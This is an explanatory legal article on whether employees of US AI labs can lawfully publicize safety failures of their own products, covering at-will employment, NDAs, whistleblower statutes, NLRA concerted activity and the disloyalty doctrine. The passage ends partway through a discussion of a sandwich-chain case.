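# Can AI Lab Employees Legally Publicize Safety Failures of Their Own Products?

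## What does it mean to publicize a safety failure legally?

People who work at AI companies are often the first to learn that a product is dangerous. A tester may find that a chatbot gives harmful medical advice, or an engineer may see a safeguard fail. United States law has no single rule on what they may then tell the public. The relevant rules come from employment law, contract law, trade secret law, the federal statute on collective action by employees, and various whistleblower laws, which forbid employers to retaliate against people who report certain kinds of wrongdoing. Most of this law is older than the AI industry. An exception is SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI (the most capable models), which took effect at the beginning of 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*.

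"Legally" can refer to several questions here: whether the company could sue the employee or a prosecutor could charge her, whether the company could fire her, and whether a court would enforce a promise of silence she signed. People tend to confuse these questions, and the answers often differ. A company can fire an employee for a disclosure that broke no law, and she may have no claim against it. A "protected disclosure" is a disclosure for which the law forbids an employer to punish the employee, so not every lawful disclosure is protected. A "public disclosure" is one made to the press or the general public, rather than to a manager, a regulator or Congress.

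### Liability, dismissal and contract

An employee who discloses confidential material faces two main liability risks. If she signed a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), the company can sue her for breaking it. She may also violate trade secret law, which protects information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that an employee who wrongfully discloses a trade secret can face a civil suit or even criminal charges. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has granted immunity only for disclosures made in confidence to a government official or an attorney, and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Liability for a public post therefore depends heavily on what it contains. Attaching internal test records might reveal a trade secret, but giving an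 opinion of a chatbot anyone can use does not.

Even if what she said was lawful, the company may be able to fire her for it. Employers in most of the country can dismiss people for lawful speech unless a specific law forbids it.

An employee's contract may also restrict what they can publicize. American courts value freedom of contract highly, so a competent adult can usually sign away a right unless the agreement would violate an important public policy. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes an example from OpenAI. In May 2024, news broke that the company was pressing departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize it, even on the basis of public facts, or lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI apologized and promised not to enforce the terms. A court might have refused to enforce them anyway, at least against a genuine whistleblower, but nobody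 could be sure of that in advance. Bullock and Arnold point out that the threat of a lawsuit can silence people even when the lawsuit would fail.

The three answers can differ. If a court refuses to enforce an NDA, the company loses its claim for breach of contract, but it may still be free to fire the person who spoke. A statute can also forbid the firing but leave the NDA enforceable. LawAI warns that companies can neutralize a whistleblower law with a broad NDA unless the law itself makes such agreements unenforceable. Trade secret law applies whatever the employee signed, so it still applies if a court strikes down the NDA.

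### At-will employment

Employment in the US is at will by default, which means an employer may dismiss an employee for any reason the law does not forbid, without showing that she did anything wrong. California, where most of the leading AI developers have their headquarters, has this rule in its Labor Code. Under Justia's *CA Labor Code § 2922* (2024), a job with no specified term can end "at the will of either party on notice to the other." An employee who is dismissed for publicizing a safety failure must therefore first identify a law or a term in her contract that prohibits dismissal for that reason.

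There are many such laws, and employers know about them. *May I fire someone based on at-will status?*, from California's chamber of commerce (CalChamber), says that employers may, but cautions that at-will status alone is no defense to most wrongful termination suits or retaliation charges. Some of the exceptions are statutes that protect a particular kind of report or a particular industry. For example, railroad and food workers have their own federal whistleblower laws. AI workers had no such federal law as of June 2025, according to *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025).

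Judges have created their own exception to at-will employment, which forbids dismissals that violate a clearly established public policy. Wilson and colleagues count 44 states that recognize some version of it. The exception may not protect an employee who warns the public about a dangerous model, because courts have required whistleblowers to point to a specific statutory violation, and a model can be dangerous even if its developer has broken no statute. LawAI is a little more hopeful and says whistleblowing often qualifies when it improves public safety or helps law enforcement, but it concedes that even an employee with a lawyer will struggle to predict how a given court will rule.

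### Why the First Amendment does not help

The First Amendment restrains the government, so it does not limit what a private company can do to an employee for speaking out. The Supreme Court restated the principle in *Manhattan Community Access Corporation v. Halleck* (2019), where Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that the Free Speech Clause "does not prohibit private abridgment of speech." Two producers had made a film critical of the private nonprofit that ran Manhattan's public access television channels, and the nonprofit later suspended them from its services. They sued under the First Amendment and lost, five votes to four.

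The exception is the state-action doctrine, under which a private body counts as the government in a few circumstances, chiefly when it performs a function that has traditionally and exclusively belonged to the state. The Court said that very few functions qualify, and held that a government license or contract, or heavy regulation, does not by itself make a company a state actor. An AI developer that sells to federal agencies or must file safety reports with a state therefore remains a private employer for this purpose.

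State courts have applied the same reasoning to dismissals. Cozen O'Connor's *#No Filter* describes a New Jersey case in which an employee named McVey tried to bring a free speech claim against a private employer. New Jersey had no statute making private employers liable for punishing constitutionally protected speech, so the court looked to decisions from other states, found that they had all rejected such claims, and rejected McVey's claim too.

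The First Amendment limits what speech legislatures can criminalize and prosecutors can charge. But an employee whose speech it protects from the government may still have no First Amendment defense if her employer disciplines her for it.

### Who receives the disclosure

Encode's *Whistleblower Protections*, a 2025 guide for AI employees, tells them that the outcome often depends on who received the report, along with what it said and which laws apply. The person or body that receives a disclosure is its recipient. An AI employee has roughly six to choose from:

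- A manager, or someone else inside the company. California's general whistleblower statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, covers internal reports as well as reports to government, as long as they concern a violation of law.
- A regulator or law enforcement agency, such as a state attorney general. This is the recipient that whistleblower laws have most clearly in view.
- Congress. Some statutes list it separately, and a company's assurances may leave it out. Wilson and colleagues noticed that OpenAI had said it did not prohibit disclosures to law enforcement agencies, a statement that did not appear to extend to Congress.
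- An outside safety organization. One of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 said the company had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator it had itself brought in, according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*; OpenAI said the three had violated policies on sensitive information.
- The press.
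- The general public, usually through a post on social media.

Wilson and colleagues sort recipients into three levels: the employer, government bodies, and everyone else. This puts a nonprofit evaluator at the same level as a newspaper, which may surprise a researcher whose job includes talking to evaluators.

Whether the law protects a disclosure can depend solely on who receives it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law on corporate fraud, protects employees of publicly traded companies who report certain kinds of misconduct. In 2011, a federal appeals court ruled against two Boeing auditors who had invoked it. Judge Silverman held in *Nicholas Tides, et al v. The Boeing Company* that the Act covers only disclosures to federal regulatory and law enforcement agencies, Congress, and the employee's supervisors. He wrote, "Leaks to the media are not protected." On that reading, the Act does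 not protect an employee who gives a reporter information about fraud, even if the information is accurate and the fraud is real.

Lawmakers have reasons for drawing the line there, since officials can investigate a disclosure while keeping it secret. LawAI worries that if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by hiring away one employee, and that publishing details of a dangerous capability could help others reproduce it. The opposing argument is that officials may do nothing, or may have no law to enforce. Wilson and colleagues quote one AI employee who thought that for urgent concerns an anonymous approach to journalists "might be the most effective" course, but said a structured channel would be preferable if one existed.

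So far the first view has prevailed, even among advocates for whistleblowers. Bullock and Arnold think the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as senators introduced it in 2025, would probably not cover disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, Ganz and Koch (2026) acknowledge that international best practice protects public disclosure when the danger is urgent or grave, or when wrongdoing goes persistently unaddressed. But they decline to recommend that protection for American bills because they consider it "unprecedented in the US."

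Federal labor law works differently from whistleblower statutes. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 (NLRA) protects most private-sector employees, with or without a union, when they act together over their working conditions. It does not limit protection to complaints made to a fixed list of recipients. *Concerted Activity*, from the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the act, says that workers may join with colleagues to take workplace problems to their employer, a government agency or the media. Protection depends on whether the employees acted together and what they were complaining about.

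### How the National Labor Relations Board works

An employee who thinks her employer has violated the NLRA files a charge with a regional office of the National Labor Relations Board (the NLRB, or the Board) rather than going straight to court. The NLRB receives some 20,000 to 30,000 charges a year, according to its *Investigate Charges* page. Agents take evidence, and the regional director typically decides within 7 to 14 weeks whether the charge has merit. If it does, the agency first tries to settle. More than 90% of meritorious cases settle at some point, according to NLRB's *What We Do*. If settlement fails, the agency issues a complaint, and the General Counsel prosecutes the case. The General Counsel is a presidential appointee who is independent of the Board, according to NLRB's *Who We Are*. An administrative law judge hears the case, and the losing side can appeal to the Board,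 whose five members act much like a court. A federal appeals court can then review the Board's order and require the employer to obey it. If the regional director instead dismisses the charge, the employee has two weeks to appeal to an office in Washington that answers to the General Counsel. No court will review the result, so the General Counsel's side of the agency controls whether a judge ever hears her case.

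Presidents appoint the Board's members, and its interpretation of the Act tends to change with the administration. The Board recently went 345 days without enough members to decide cases after President Trump fired one of them, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *After a year without a quorum*. By December 2026 it had a quorum again, with a Republican majority. Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift* reported in August, when the Senate confirmed the third Republican member, that the Board was about to start reconsidering Biden-era precedents. A pro-employee ruling still in force in December 2026 may therefore be overturned within a year.

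### A tester with logs

In a hypothetical case, a tester works for an AI lab in California. Her job has no fixed term, and she signed the lab's standard confidentiality agreement when she joined. The lab has released a model to the public, and she has internal logs of test questions and the model's replies, in which it recommends dangerous doses of medicine. She does not know of any patient who has been harmed, and nobody has established that the lab has broken a law.

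- In version A, she posts the logs on social media. She acts alone.
- In version B, she and four colleagues post a joint statement. It includes no logs, and it says that cuts to testing time caused the failure.
- In version C, she sends the logs to the state attorney general.

In Versions A and C, the same person gives the same logs to different recipients. Versions A and B both reach the public, but in B five employees speak together, complain about how the lab runs their work, and hand over no internal records. In any version, the lab might fire her, sue her over the logs or the statement, or invoke the agreement she signed, and she would need a separate legal response to each.

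## Which AI lab employees does federal labor law cover, and when do they act together?

The NLRA may protect employees who complain about something that breaks no safety law. Section 7 of the Act (*Right of employees as to organization, collective bargaining, etc*, U.S. Code, 2023) gives employees the right to form unions, bargain through them, and take part in other "concerted activities" for their "mutual aid or protection." Section 8(a)(1) makes it an unfair labor practice for an employer to interfere with these rights, including by firing someone for using them.

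A dismissed AI researcher who relies on Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act has to show that the Act covers her and that she engaged in concerted activity, meaning she acted with or for colleagues or tried to start group action. Two employees are enough to make a group, and they don't need a union, according to an archived NLRB page, *What is the National Labor Relations Act*. She must also show that the purpose was to improve employees' lot as employees, which is often the hard part when the complaint is about a product.

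### Who counts as an employee

The Act covers most technical staff at a private AI company. High pay, a doctorate or a large grant of stock does not exclude an employee, and the Act expressly includes professional employees. The main exclusions are supervisors, managerial employees and independent contractors.

Section 2(11) defines a supervisor as someone with the power to hire, fire, suspend, lay off, recall, transfer, promote, discipline or reward other employees, assign their work, responsibly direct them, or settle their grievances. Any one of these twelve powers is enough, as is the power to effectively recommend such an action. The person must hold the power on the employer's behalf, and using it must require independent judgment rather than routine or clerical decisions. The party claiming that someone is a supervisor must prove it, and in a dismissal case that is usually the employer.

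A "research lead" at an AI lab could be an employee or a supervisor, because the job title doesn't decide which. Suppose one plans experiments, reviews two colleagues' code and tells them which bug to fix first. In *Oakwood Healthcare* (2006), the Board held that "assigning" means setting someone's place, time or significant overall duties, so telling a colleague to do one particular task is not enough. It also held that a person "responsibly directs" others only if she can correct their work and may suffer consequences when they do it badly. This lead is probably an employee. If she also decides whom to hire, or writes the ratings that determine her colleagues' bonuses, she is probably a supervisor. *Oakwood* is not among the precedents that the NLRB's General Counsel listed for reconsideration in August 2026.

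In *Parker-Robb Chevrolet* (1982), the Board held that an employer may generally fire a supervisor for joining employees' concerted activity, such as a protest, even when the Act protects the employees. This matters at AI labs because the people who know most about a safety decision may also run teams.

The courts created the exclusion for managerial employees. In *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974) and *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the Supreme Court applied it to people who make an employer's policies or have real discretion in carrying them out, even if they supervise nobody. A researcher who writes the lab's rules on when a model is safe to release, and whose recommendations the executives normally adopt, might be managerial. A tester who runs the evaluations those rules require is not managerial, even if the work takes great expertise.

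The Act also excludes independent contractors, which could affect freelance red-teamers (people hired to provoke a model into misbehaving) and data workers. To decide whether someone is an employee, the Board uses a common-law test that depends largely on who controls the work. A contract that calls someone a contractor does not decide the question. In September 2026, a regional director applied the test to residential assistants at Stanford and found that they were employees because they worked under the university's control in exchange for pay, according to OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia*. Someone who works at an AI lab through a staffing firm may be an employee of that firm.

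The Act generally does not apply outside the United States. In *Asplundh Tree Expert Co. v. NLRB* (2004), a federal appeals court held that it did not protect American workers even on a temporary job in Canada. Researchers in an American lab's London or Zurich office therefore have to rely on local law.

Former employees have partial coverage. The Act's definition of an employee includes someone who lost her job because of an unfair labor practice, so being out of work does not end her claim. Since *Briggs Manufacturing* (1947), the Board has also read "employee" to include former employees of a particular employer. But someone who resigned before speaking has no dismissal to challenge, and her main worry will be the agreements she signed.

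### SpaceX, xAI and the Railway Labor Act

The NLRA also excludes employers subject to the Railway Labor Act, a 1926 law on railroads that Congress extended to airlines in 1936. The exclusion became important to the AI industry in February 2026, when SpaceX absorbed xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot. The Next Web describes the merger in *xAI told staff to stop mingling with Cursor employees*.

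SpaceX had been fighting the NLRB over eight engineers it fired after they were involved in an open letter criticizing its chief executive, Elon Musk. The engineers filed charges in November 2022, and the NLRB issued a complaint in January 2024. SpaceX sued the next day, arguing that the agency's structure was unconstitutional, and later that month it argued that it was an air carrier. In 2025, under a new administration, the NLRB referred the air carrier question to the National Mediation Board, which administers the Railway Labor Act.

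The National Mediation Board agreed with SpaceX on January 14, 2026, in *53 NMB No. 8*. It reasoned that rockets pass through the same airspace as airliners and that SpaceX offers its launches to the public, since anyone can email the company to begin buying one. It also relied on the letters and packages that SpaceX carries to astronauts under its NASA contracts. The engineers had objected that Congress never extended the law to space companies and that SpaceX picks its customers.

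The NLRB then dismissed the engineers' charges for lack of jurisdiction, so after more than three years they never got a ruling on whether the firings were illegal. Workers under the Railway Labor Act have no equivalent of the NLRA's broad protection for collective action, according to Insurance Journal's *Labor Board Gives Up Oversight of Musk’s SpaceX* (2026). In June a federal appeals court dismissed SpaceX's appeal in its suit against the NLRB (Mealey's, *5th Circuit Tosses SpaceX Appeal in NLRB Suit After NMB Jurisdiction Decision*, 2026).

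It is unclear whether xAI's staff are now in the same position, and no ruling on them had come to light by early December 2026. The National Mediation Board limited its conclusion to SpaceX and "its employees involved in space transportation operations," which does not seem to describe people who train chatbots. In a footnote, the board discussed a 1963 case in which a federal appeals court refused to apply the Railway Labor Act to Pan Am employees who maintained a nuclear research station, because their work had nothing to do with Pan Am's flights. The board noted that nobody had made that argument about the SpaceX engineers, but an xAI researcher could make it.

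SpaceX would also have an argument, because the Railway Labor Act covers every person who "performs any work as an employee" of an air carrier, with no exception for programmers. The answer may also depend on whether xAI's staff work for a separate subsidiary. If they do, the mediation board usually applies a two-part test of whether they do work that airline employees traditionally do and whether a carrier owns or controls their employer. Training language models would seem to fail the first part. The better reading is therefore that the NLRA still covers most xAI researchers, but one who files a charge can expect a long dispute about jurisdiction before anyone considers why she was fired.

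Employees can sue under state law either way. The SpaceX engineers are also suing in California for harassment and retaliation. *SpaceX loses bid to force fired workers' harassment case into arbitration* (Santiago, 2026) reported in November that the company had failed to move that case out of court. A former xAI engineer has also sued in a California state court, alleging that the company fired him for raising safety concerns about Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*.

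### The test for concerted activity

The leading case on acting alone is about a safety whistleblower. Kenneth Prill, a truck driver for Meyers Industries, refused to drive a truck with faulty brakes and asked state inspectors to look at it. The company fired him. In *Meyers I* (1984), the Board ruled against him because he had acted by himself. It held that activity is concerted when an employee engages in it "with or on the authority of other employees," and not solely on his own behalf. Other people on the road had an obvious interest in his brakes, but that did not make his actions concerted.

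A union contract can change the result. In *NLRB v. City Disposal Systems*, decided the same year, another driver had refused to drive a truck because of its brakes. His union's contract said that drivers need not operate unsafe vehicles. The Supreme Court held that an employee who honestly and reasonably invokes a right in a union contract is engaged in concerted activity, even when he acts alone. Employees at a lab without a union have no such contract to invoke.

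An appeals court sent Prill's case back to the Board, which ruled against him again in *Meyers II* (1986) but explained that one person's conduct can sometimes count as concerted activity. It counts when an employee seeks "to initiate or to induce or to prepare for group action," or brings a "truly group" complaint to management. A conversation between one speaker and one listener can be enough, because it can be the first step in organizing. The Board said this was a factual question to be decided on all the evidence.

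Later Boards have disagreed about how generously to apply this. *Alstate Maintenance* (2019) concerned an airport baggage handler who complained, in front of his coworkers, that an earlier job like the one they had just been given had brought no tip. The Board held that this was not concerted activity. It said that speaking in front of colleagues, or saying "we," does not automatically make a complaint a group one, and it listed five factors that would help to show an intention to start group action:

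- The employee spoke at a meeting that the employer had called to announce a decision about working conditions.
- The decision affected several of the employees present.
- The speaker was protesting and not merely asking how the decision would work.
- The protest was about the effect on the workforce, or part of it, and not only on the speaker.
- The meeting was the employees' first chance to respond, so the speaker could not have consulted them beforehand.

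In *Miller Plastic Products, Inc* (2023), the NLRB overruled *Alstate*, whose test it called "unduly restrictive." Ronald Vincer worked at a Pennsylvania plastics plant and in March 2020 had been telling colleagues that it should close during the pandemic. At a staff meeting, he said that the company lacked proper precautions and that employees should not be working. A week later he asked a manager about the rules for returning to work after COVID exposure, and the company fired him the next day. The Board held that Vincer had raised a group complaint at the meeting and that his later question grew out of it. It went back to weighing all the evidence instead of applying a checklist. One member objected that overruling *Alstate* was unnecessary because Vincer would have won under it too, and the majority agreed that he would have won.

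A federal appeals court reviewed the decision in June 2025 in *Miller Plastic Products Inc v. National Labor Relations Board* (McKee, 2025). Courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute, so the judges interpreted "concerted" for themselves. They agreed with the Board's understanding in the *Meyers* cases and upheld the finding that Vincer's conduct was protected. They sent back only the question of whether the company would have fired him anyway.

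*Miller Plastic* may not last, because the NLRB's General Counsel, Crystal Carey, announced in August 2026 that she intends to ask the Board to revisit it. *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (Carey, 2026) tells regional offices to apply existing law in the meantime. The Board's new Republican majority overturned its first precedent in September, on a different subject, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. No known decision had overruled *Miller Plastic* by early December 2026, and the law firm Jackson Lewis advises that existing precedents control until the Board changes them.

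A return to *Alstate* would mostly hurt people who speak up alone, because employees who plainly act as a group are engaged in concerted activity under *Meyers*. OnLabor's *Miller Plastic Explores Concertedness* points out that the National Labor Relations Board claimed to follow *Meyers* in both *Alstate* and the older precedent that *Alstate* replaced.

### When one person's post counts

A lone post usually fails the test because publishing something is different from acting with coworkers. It doesn't become concerted even if thousands of strangers share it. Coworkers' private agreement isn't enough either if the employee neither spoke for them nor tried to get them to act. The Board still rejects purely individual complaints under the broader test. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Board upheld a ruling that GE Appliances had not violated the Act by firing an employee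 over her own objection to mandatory overtime.

One employee's post can count as concerted activity if she is trying to start group action. For example, an engineer might write that the lab has cut testing time in half and ask colleagues to join her in demanding that management restore it. Under *Meyers II*, her post can qualify even if no one joins her. Her case would be stronger if coworkers could see the post and it proposed a joint step. An employee's appeal for support can be implicit, but the less she says to or about her colleagues, the more the Board has to infer.

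An employee can also be continuing something the group has already begun. In *Three D, LLC* (2014), employees of a sports bar had been complaining at work about mistakes in their tax withholding. A former employee raised the subject on Facebook, where one current employee commented and another clicked "Like." The bar fired both current employees. The Board treated the online exchange as part of the discussion that had started at work and found the firings unlawful. An AI engineer who posts after weeks of meetings about rushed evaluations could make a similar argument, especially if she has messages showing that colleagues shared the complaint or asked her to speak for them.

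Employees of Vermont Information Processing, a software company, built a spreadsheet to share their salaries. Within 90 minutes of finding it, management fired the employee who created it. Three others lost their jobs after discussing the spreadsheet and his dismissal in online chats. In May 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the first employee's claim. It also accepted that when a company fires one member of a group over a shared project, the others' discussion of the firing extends their group activity, according to the NLRB's summary for that week (2026). But the three others lost because the complaint was about the spreadsheet, while the Board had relied on chats about "workplace conditions" in general. Employees should therefore describe all of their group activity in the charge.

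### The tester's two public statements

In Version A, the tester posts the logs by herself. On these facts, her post is not concerted activity under *Miller Plastic* or *Alstate*, so Section 7 does not stop the lab from firing her for it. Patients' interest in safe medical advice does not make her post concerted, just as the danger to other motorists did not make Prill's conduct concerted. She would have a stronger case if her team had already complained together about the shortened testing and she posted to press that complaint, or if her post called on colleagues to act. She would still have to meet the purpose requirement and defend her release of internal records.

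In Version B, five colleagues publish a joint statement blaming the failure on cuts to testing time. This is concerted activity under any of the tests above, and overruling *Miller Plastic* would not change that. The lab's lawyers would be more likely to dispute whether the law covers everyone who signed. If one of the five is a team lead who decides on hiring or bonuses, the lab could probably fire her for signing, while the other four would keep whatever protection they have. If the lab is xAI, all five may first have to show that the NLRB has jurisdiction over their employer.

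## When is public criticism of an AI product protected, and when is protection lost?

When employees jointly criticize their company's product, Section 7 protects them only if they are trying to improve their lot as employees. Even then, they can lose protection because of what they say or how they say it. The leading cases involve nursing homes, television and a sandwich chain, so applying them to an AI lab takes some guesswork.

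### Appeals to people outside the company

The Supreme Court held in *Eastex, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1978) that employees may look for help outside the company. The union at a Texas paper company had asked to hand out a newsletter at the plant. In it, the union urged employees to write to their legislators about a plan to amend the state constitution to include the state's "right-to-work" law, which bars contracts that require union membership. The union also criticized the President for vetoing a minimum wage increase and asked employees to register to vote. The company refused permission because it saw no connection between either subject and its dealings with the union.

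The union won by seven votes to two. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that employees keep their protection when they seek better conditions "through channels outside the immediate employee-employer relationship." He cited earlier cases on appeals to agencies, courts and legislators. The paper company did not control the minimum wage and already paid its staff more than the minimum, but the Board could reasonably find that raising it tends to push up other wages.

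Powell also assumed that at some point the link between an activity and employees' interests becomes "so attenuated" that Section 7 no longer covers it. He declined to say where that point lies and left the Board to decide case by case.

Complaints to customers can also be protected. In a case about a child care company, the NLRB objected to a rule requiring employees to take complaints about their work to the center's director first, because it stopped them from going to other people, including the children's parents. An AI lab's employees can likewise take a complaint about their work to a newspaper or to the lab's users. But it is difficult to show that a complaint about a model is a complaint about their work.

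Employees are sometimes protected when they advocate for people who are not employees. In *American Federation for Children* (2024), the Board voted 3–1 to protect such advocacy when it can benefit the employees themselves, McKnight's Senior Living reported. Engineers might rely on this decision if they speak up for the freelancers who label a lab's training data. Applying it to advocacy for the public would be a stretch, since a chatbot's users are not fellow workers who might help the engineers in return. The decision still stood in late September 2026, but the current Board could overrule it.

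### Concern for patients and clients

The Board has repeatedly ruled against employees who spoke up only for the people they served. In *Lutheran Social Service of Minnesota* (1980), staff at a home for troubled youth complained that incompetent managers were threatening the quality of the program and the children's welfare. The Board held that Section 7 did not protect them. It also denied protection to occupational therapists who criticized how a hospital ran a program for children, and to nursing home employees who testified to state regulators about patient abuse.

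The fullest discussion is in the NLRB's *Orchard Park Health Care Center, Inc. d/b/a Waters of Orchard Park* (2004). During a heat wave in July 2002, part of a nursing home near Buffalo had no central air-conditioning, and the home had sent four residents to the hospital in four days. Other residents were lethargic and taking off their clothes. Carol Gunnersen, a nurse, called the state's patient care hotline and passed the phone to Kathleen Reed, a nursing assistant, who asked the state to come and look. The home suspended both women and then fired Reed.

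All five members of the Board agreed that the two women had acted together, but the Board ruled against them 3–2, holding that they had called out of concern for the residents and not to improve their own conditions. This was a strict reading of the facts, because Reed had felt ill that afternoon, a supervisor had refused to let her go home, and she told the hotline that the staff had no water. But she had also pretended to be a resident's relative, and Gunnersen testified that the call "wasn't for working conditions." The majority commended both women and suggested that they might have a claim under state whistleblower law. It gave no weight to the fact that they had gone to a government agency.

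Member Ronald Meisburg, who agreed with the result, made the argument that matters most for AI employees. He said the NLRA "is not a general whistleblowers' statute" and called patients' well-being the "product" of a nursing home. Factory workers may care a great deal about the goods they make, he wrote, but the nature of those goods is not a condition of their employment.

The two dissenters, Wilma Liebman and Dennis Walsh, thought that the two subjects were often impossible to separate in health care. The women's job was to look after residents, and the heat changed how they had to do it, since supervisors had told them to keep giving residents extra fluids. The dissenters also distinguished an employee's motive from her purpose, arguing that a nurse can act entirely out of compassion and still be trying to change a working condition. The majority agreed that an employee's testimony about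 her motive would not necessarily defeat her claim if the objective facts showed an effort to protect working conditions, but it thought the facts here did not show one.

Employees have done better when they connected the quality of care to staffing. A nurse named Wells made three statements about staffing problems at Valley Hospital in Nevada, and the hospital fired her. The Board ruled for her in *Valley Hospital Medical Center, Inc* (2007), and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, enforced the order in 2009. By then nobody disputed that her statements related to an ongoing labor dispute. Short staffing gives patients at least as much reason to worry as a hot room does, but it also makes each nurse work harder.

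### Is AI safety a working condition?

Testers at an AI lab can make an argument much like the nurses'. If a lab halves the time it allows for evaluating a model, its testers may have to work longer hours, skip checks they consider necessary, and answer for it when something goes wrong. Deadlines, team size and available tools are working conditions, so a complaint about them is still a complaint about work even if the employees mention the danger to users.

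Some staff can also point to harm they may suffer themselves. People who test a model's handling of violent or sexual material have to read what it produces, so a complaint that the lab gives them too much of it, with too little support, concerns their own health. Staff may also face legal liability. In *Parr Lance Ambulance Service* (1982), the Board protected an ambulance crew who refused to work with inadequate equipment, partly because they could be sued, or lose their certification, if they failed to give proper care. Few AI testers hold a license that a state can revoke, but an employee whose name goes on a safety report to a regulator would have a better claim, particularly if her managers had pressed her to approve unfinished tests.

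A more ambitious argument builds on the dissent in *Waters of Orchard Park*. The nursing home had posted a state notice requiring staff to report mistreatment, and the dissenters thought this made reporting part of the job. A lab that hires people to find dangerous behavior and tells its staff to report it has arguably made reporting part of the job too. The dissenters also cited Cynthia Estlund, a law professor who argued in 1992 that employees act for "mutual aid or protection" when they express shared concerns about how their work affects the world. Her description would fit researchers who joined a lab because of its promises about safety.

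The best reply is Meisburg's argument that almost everyone at a company works on its product, so if a product's quality became a working condition whenever employees cared about it, the purpose requirement would exclude very little. How much risk to accept in releasing a model is a business decision, even though it affects the people who build it. The health care cases also may not apply to software. The dissenters themselves cited a court's refusal to compare an ambulance crew, who treat patients, to a mechanic who services the ambulance. Most AI testers never meet the model's users, so they seem more like the mechanic.

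This reply is strong against the ambitious argument, which the Board's majority rejected even for nurses, but much weaker against a complaint about testing time or staffing. The majority in *Waters of Orchard Park* accepted that nurses may complain about staffing and its effect on patients, and added that Reed and Gunnersen might have won if they had complained that thirst was keeping them from doing their jobs. By the same logic, "we cannot test this model properly in two weeks" is probably a complaint about working conditions, but "this model is dangerous" probably is not. Adding that an AI catastrophe could kill the lab's own staff would not help much, because they would face that danger as members of the public, not as employees.

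### Attacks on the employer's product

Employees with a proper purpose can still lose protection under the disloyalty doctrine, the rule that Section 7 does not cover certain attacks on an employer's product. The Supreme Court set out the doctrine in *National Labor Relations Board v. Local Union No. 1229* (1953), which lawyers call *Jefferson Standard* after the broadcasting company involved.

Jefferson Standard had just started the only television service in Charlotte, North Carolina, and was losing about $10,000 a month on it. Its technicians were in a dispute with the company over whether an arbitrator could review dismissals. They had picketed in their free time for weeks while the company kept paying them. In August 1949, several of them began distributing 5,000 handbills headed "Is Charlotte a second-class city?" The handbills complained that the station showed only film, some of it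 years old, and could not cover local events because the company had not bought the equipment. They were signed "WBT Technicians" and did not mention the union or the dispute. The company fired ten people. The Board ordered it to take back one, who had not been involved with the handbills, and let the other nine dismissals stand.

The Supreme Court agreed, six votes to three. The Act bars the Board from reinstating anyone dismissed "for cause," and Justice Harold Burton considered disloyalty the most basic cause. The technicians had attacked the company's product "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm the company's reputation and reduce its income." They had not connected the attack to wages, hours or working conditions, and the policies they criticized were management's responsibility. Burton added that the technicians would have lost protection because of their methods even if Section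 7 had otherwise covered the handbills.

It made no difference that the technicians had not deliberately misstated any facts. The Board had objected that they claimed to speak "as experts, in the interest of consumers and the public at large." An AI safety researcher would naturally present a public warning this way, and many readers would trust it more for that reason, but under *Jefferson Standard* presenting it that way counts against her.

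Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the three dissenters, noted that the Act does not mention disloyalty. The later decisions suggest he was right to predict that such a vague idea would leave each case to the personal judgment of Board members and judges, and would cause needless litigation.

In 2000, the Board tried to make the doctrine more definite with a two-part test (Baker McKenzie, 2017). It asks whether the audience would understand that the appeal arises from a labor dispute, and whether the statements were so "disloyal, reckless or maliciously untrue" that the employees should lose protection. The law firm says the test made it much harder for employers to justify punishing disloyalty during a dispute.

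Satellite television technicians benefited from this approach in a case that began in 2006. They worked in Florida for MasTec, a contractor that installed receivers for DirecTV. A new policy cut their pay when they connected too few receivers to customers' phone lines. They took the dispute to a local television station and said in an interview that the company had also encouraged them to mislead customers, for example by warning that a receiver might "blow up" without the connection. According to Fierce Network, 26 technicians lost their jobs.

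The administrative law judge thought the technicians had gone too far, but the Board disagreed, and in 2016 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Board 2–1. The court held that employees may be disloyal and disparaging "in some measure," as quoted in the Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review*, but not flagrantly, out of all proportion to their grievance. The technicians had spoken about an ongoing pay dispute. The court also noted that they had approached the station only after repeatedly trying to settle it with MasTec, according to Labor Relations Update's *Split D.C. Circuit Panel Upholds NLRB* (2016).

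The same court had been less forgiving in *Endicott Interconnect Technologies v. NLRB* (2006). An employee of an electronics manufacturer told a newspaper that layoffs had left gaps in the company's technical knowledge, then wrote on the newspaper's website that managers were ruining the business. Although the layoffs were plainly a labor matter, the court held that his remarks were so disparaging that he had lost his protection, and it faulted the Board for giving disloyalty too little attention. An AI engineer who says that cuts to a safety team have left nobody who understands the model would be making a similar complaint.

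The decision most threatening to AI employees came from a dispute at MikLin Enterprises, which ran ten Jimmy John's shops in and around Minneapolis. In 2011, workers there campaigned for paid sick leave. They put up posters showing two identical sandwiches, one supposedly made by a healthy worker and the other by a sick one, and suggested that customers couldn't tell them apart. They also asked customers to help them win sick days. MikLin fired six employees and gave three others final warnings, according to the NLRB, which ruled for the workers.

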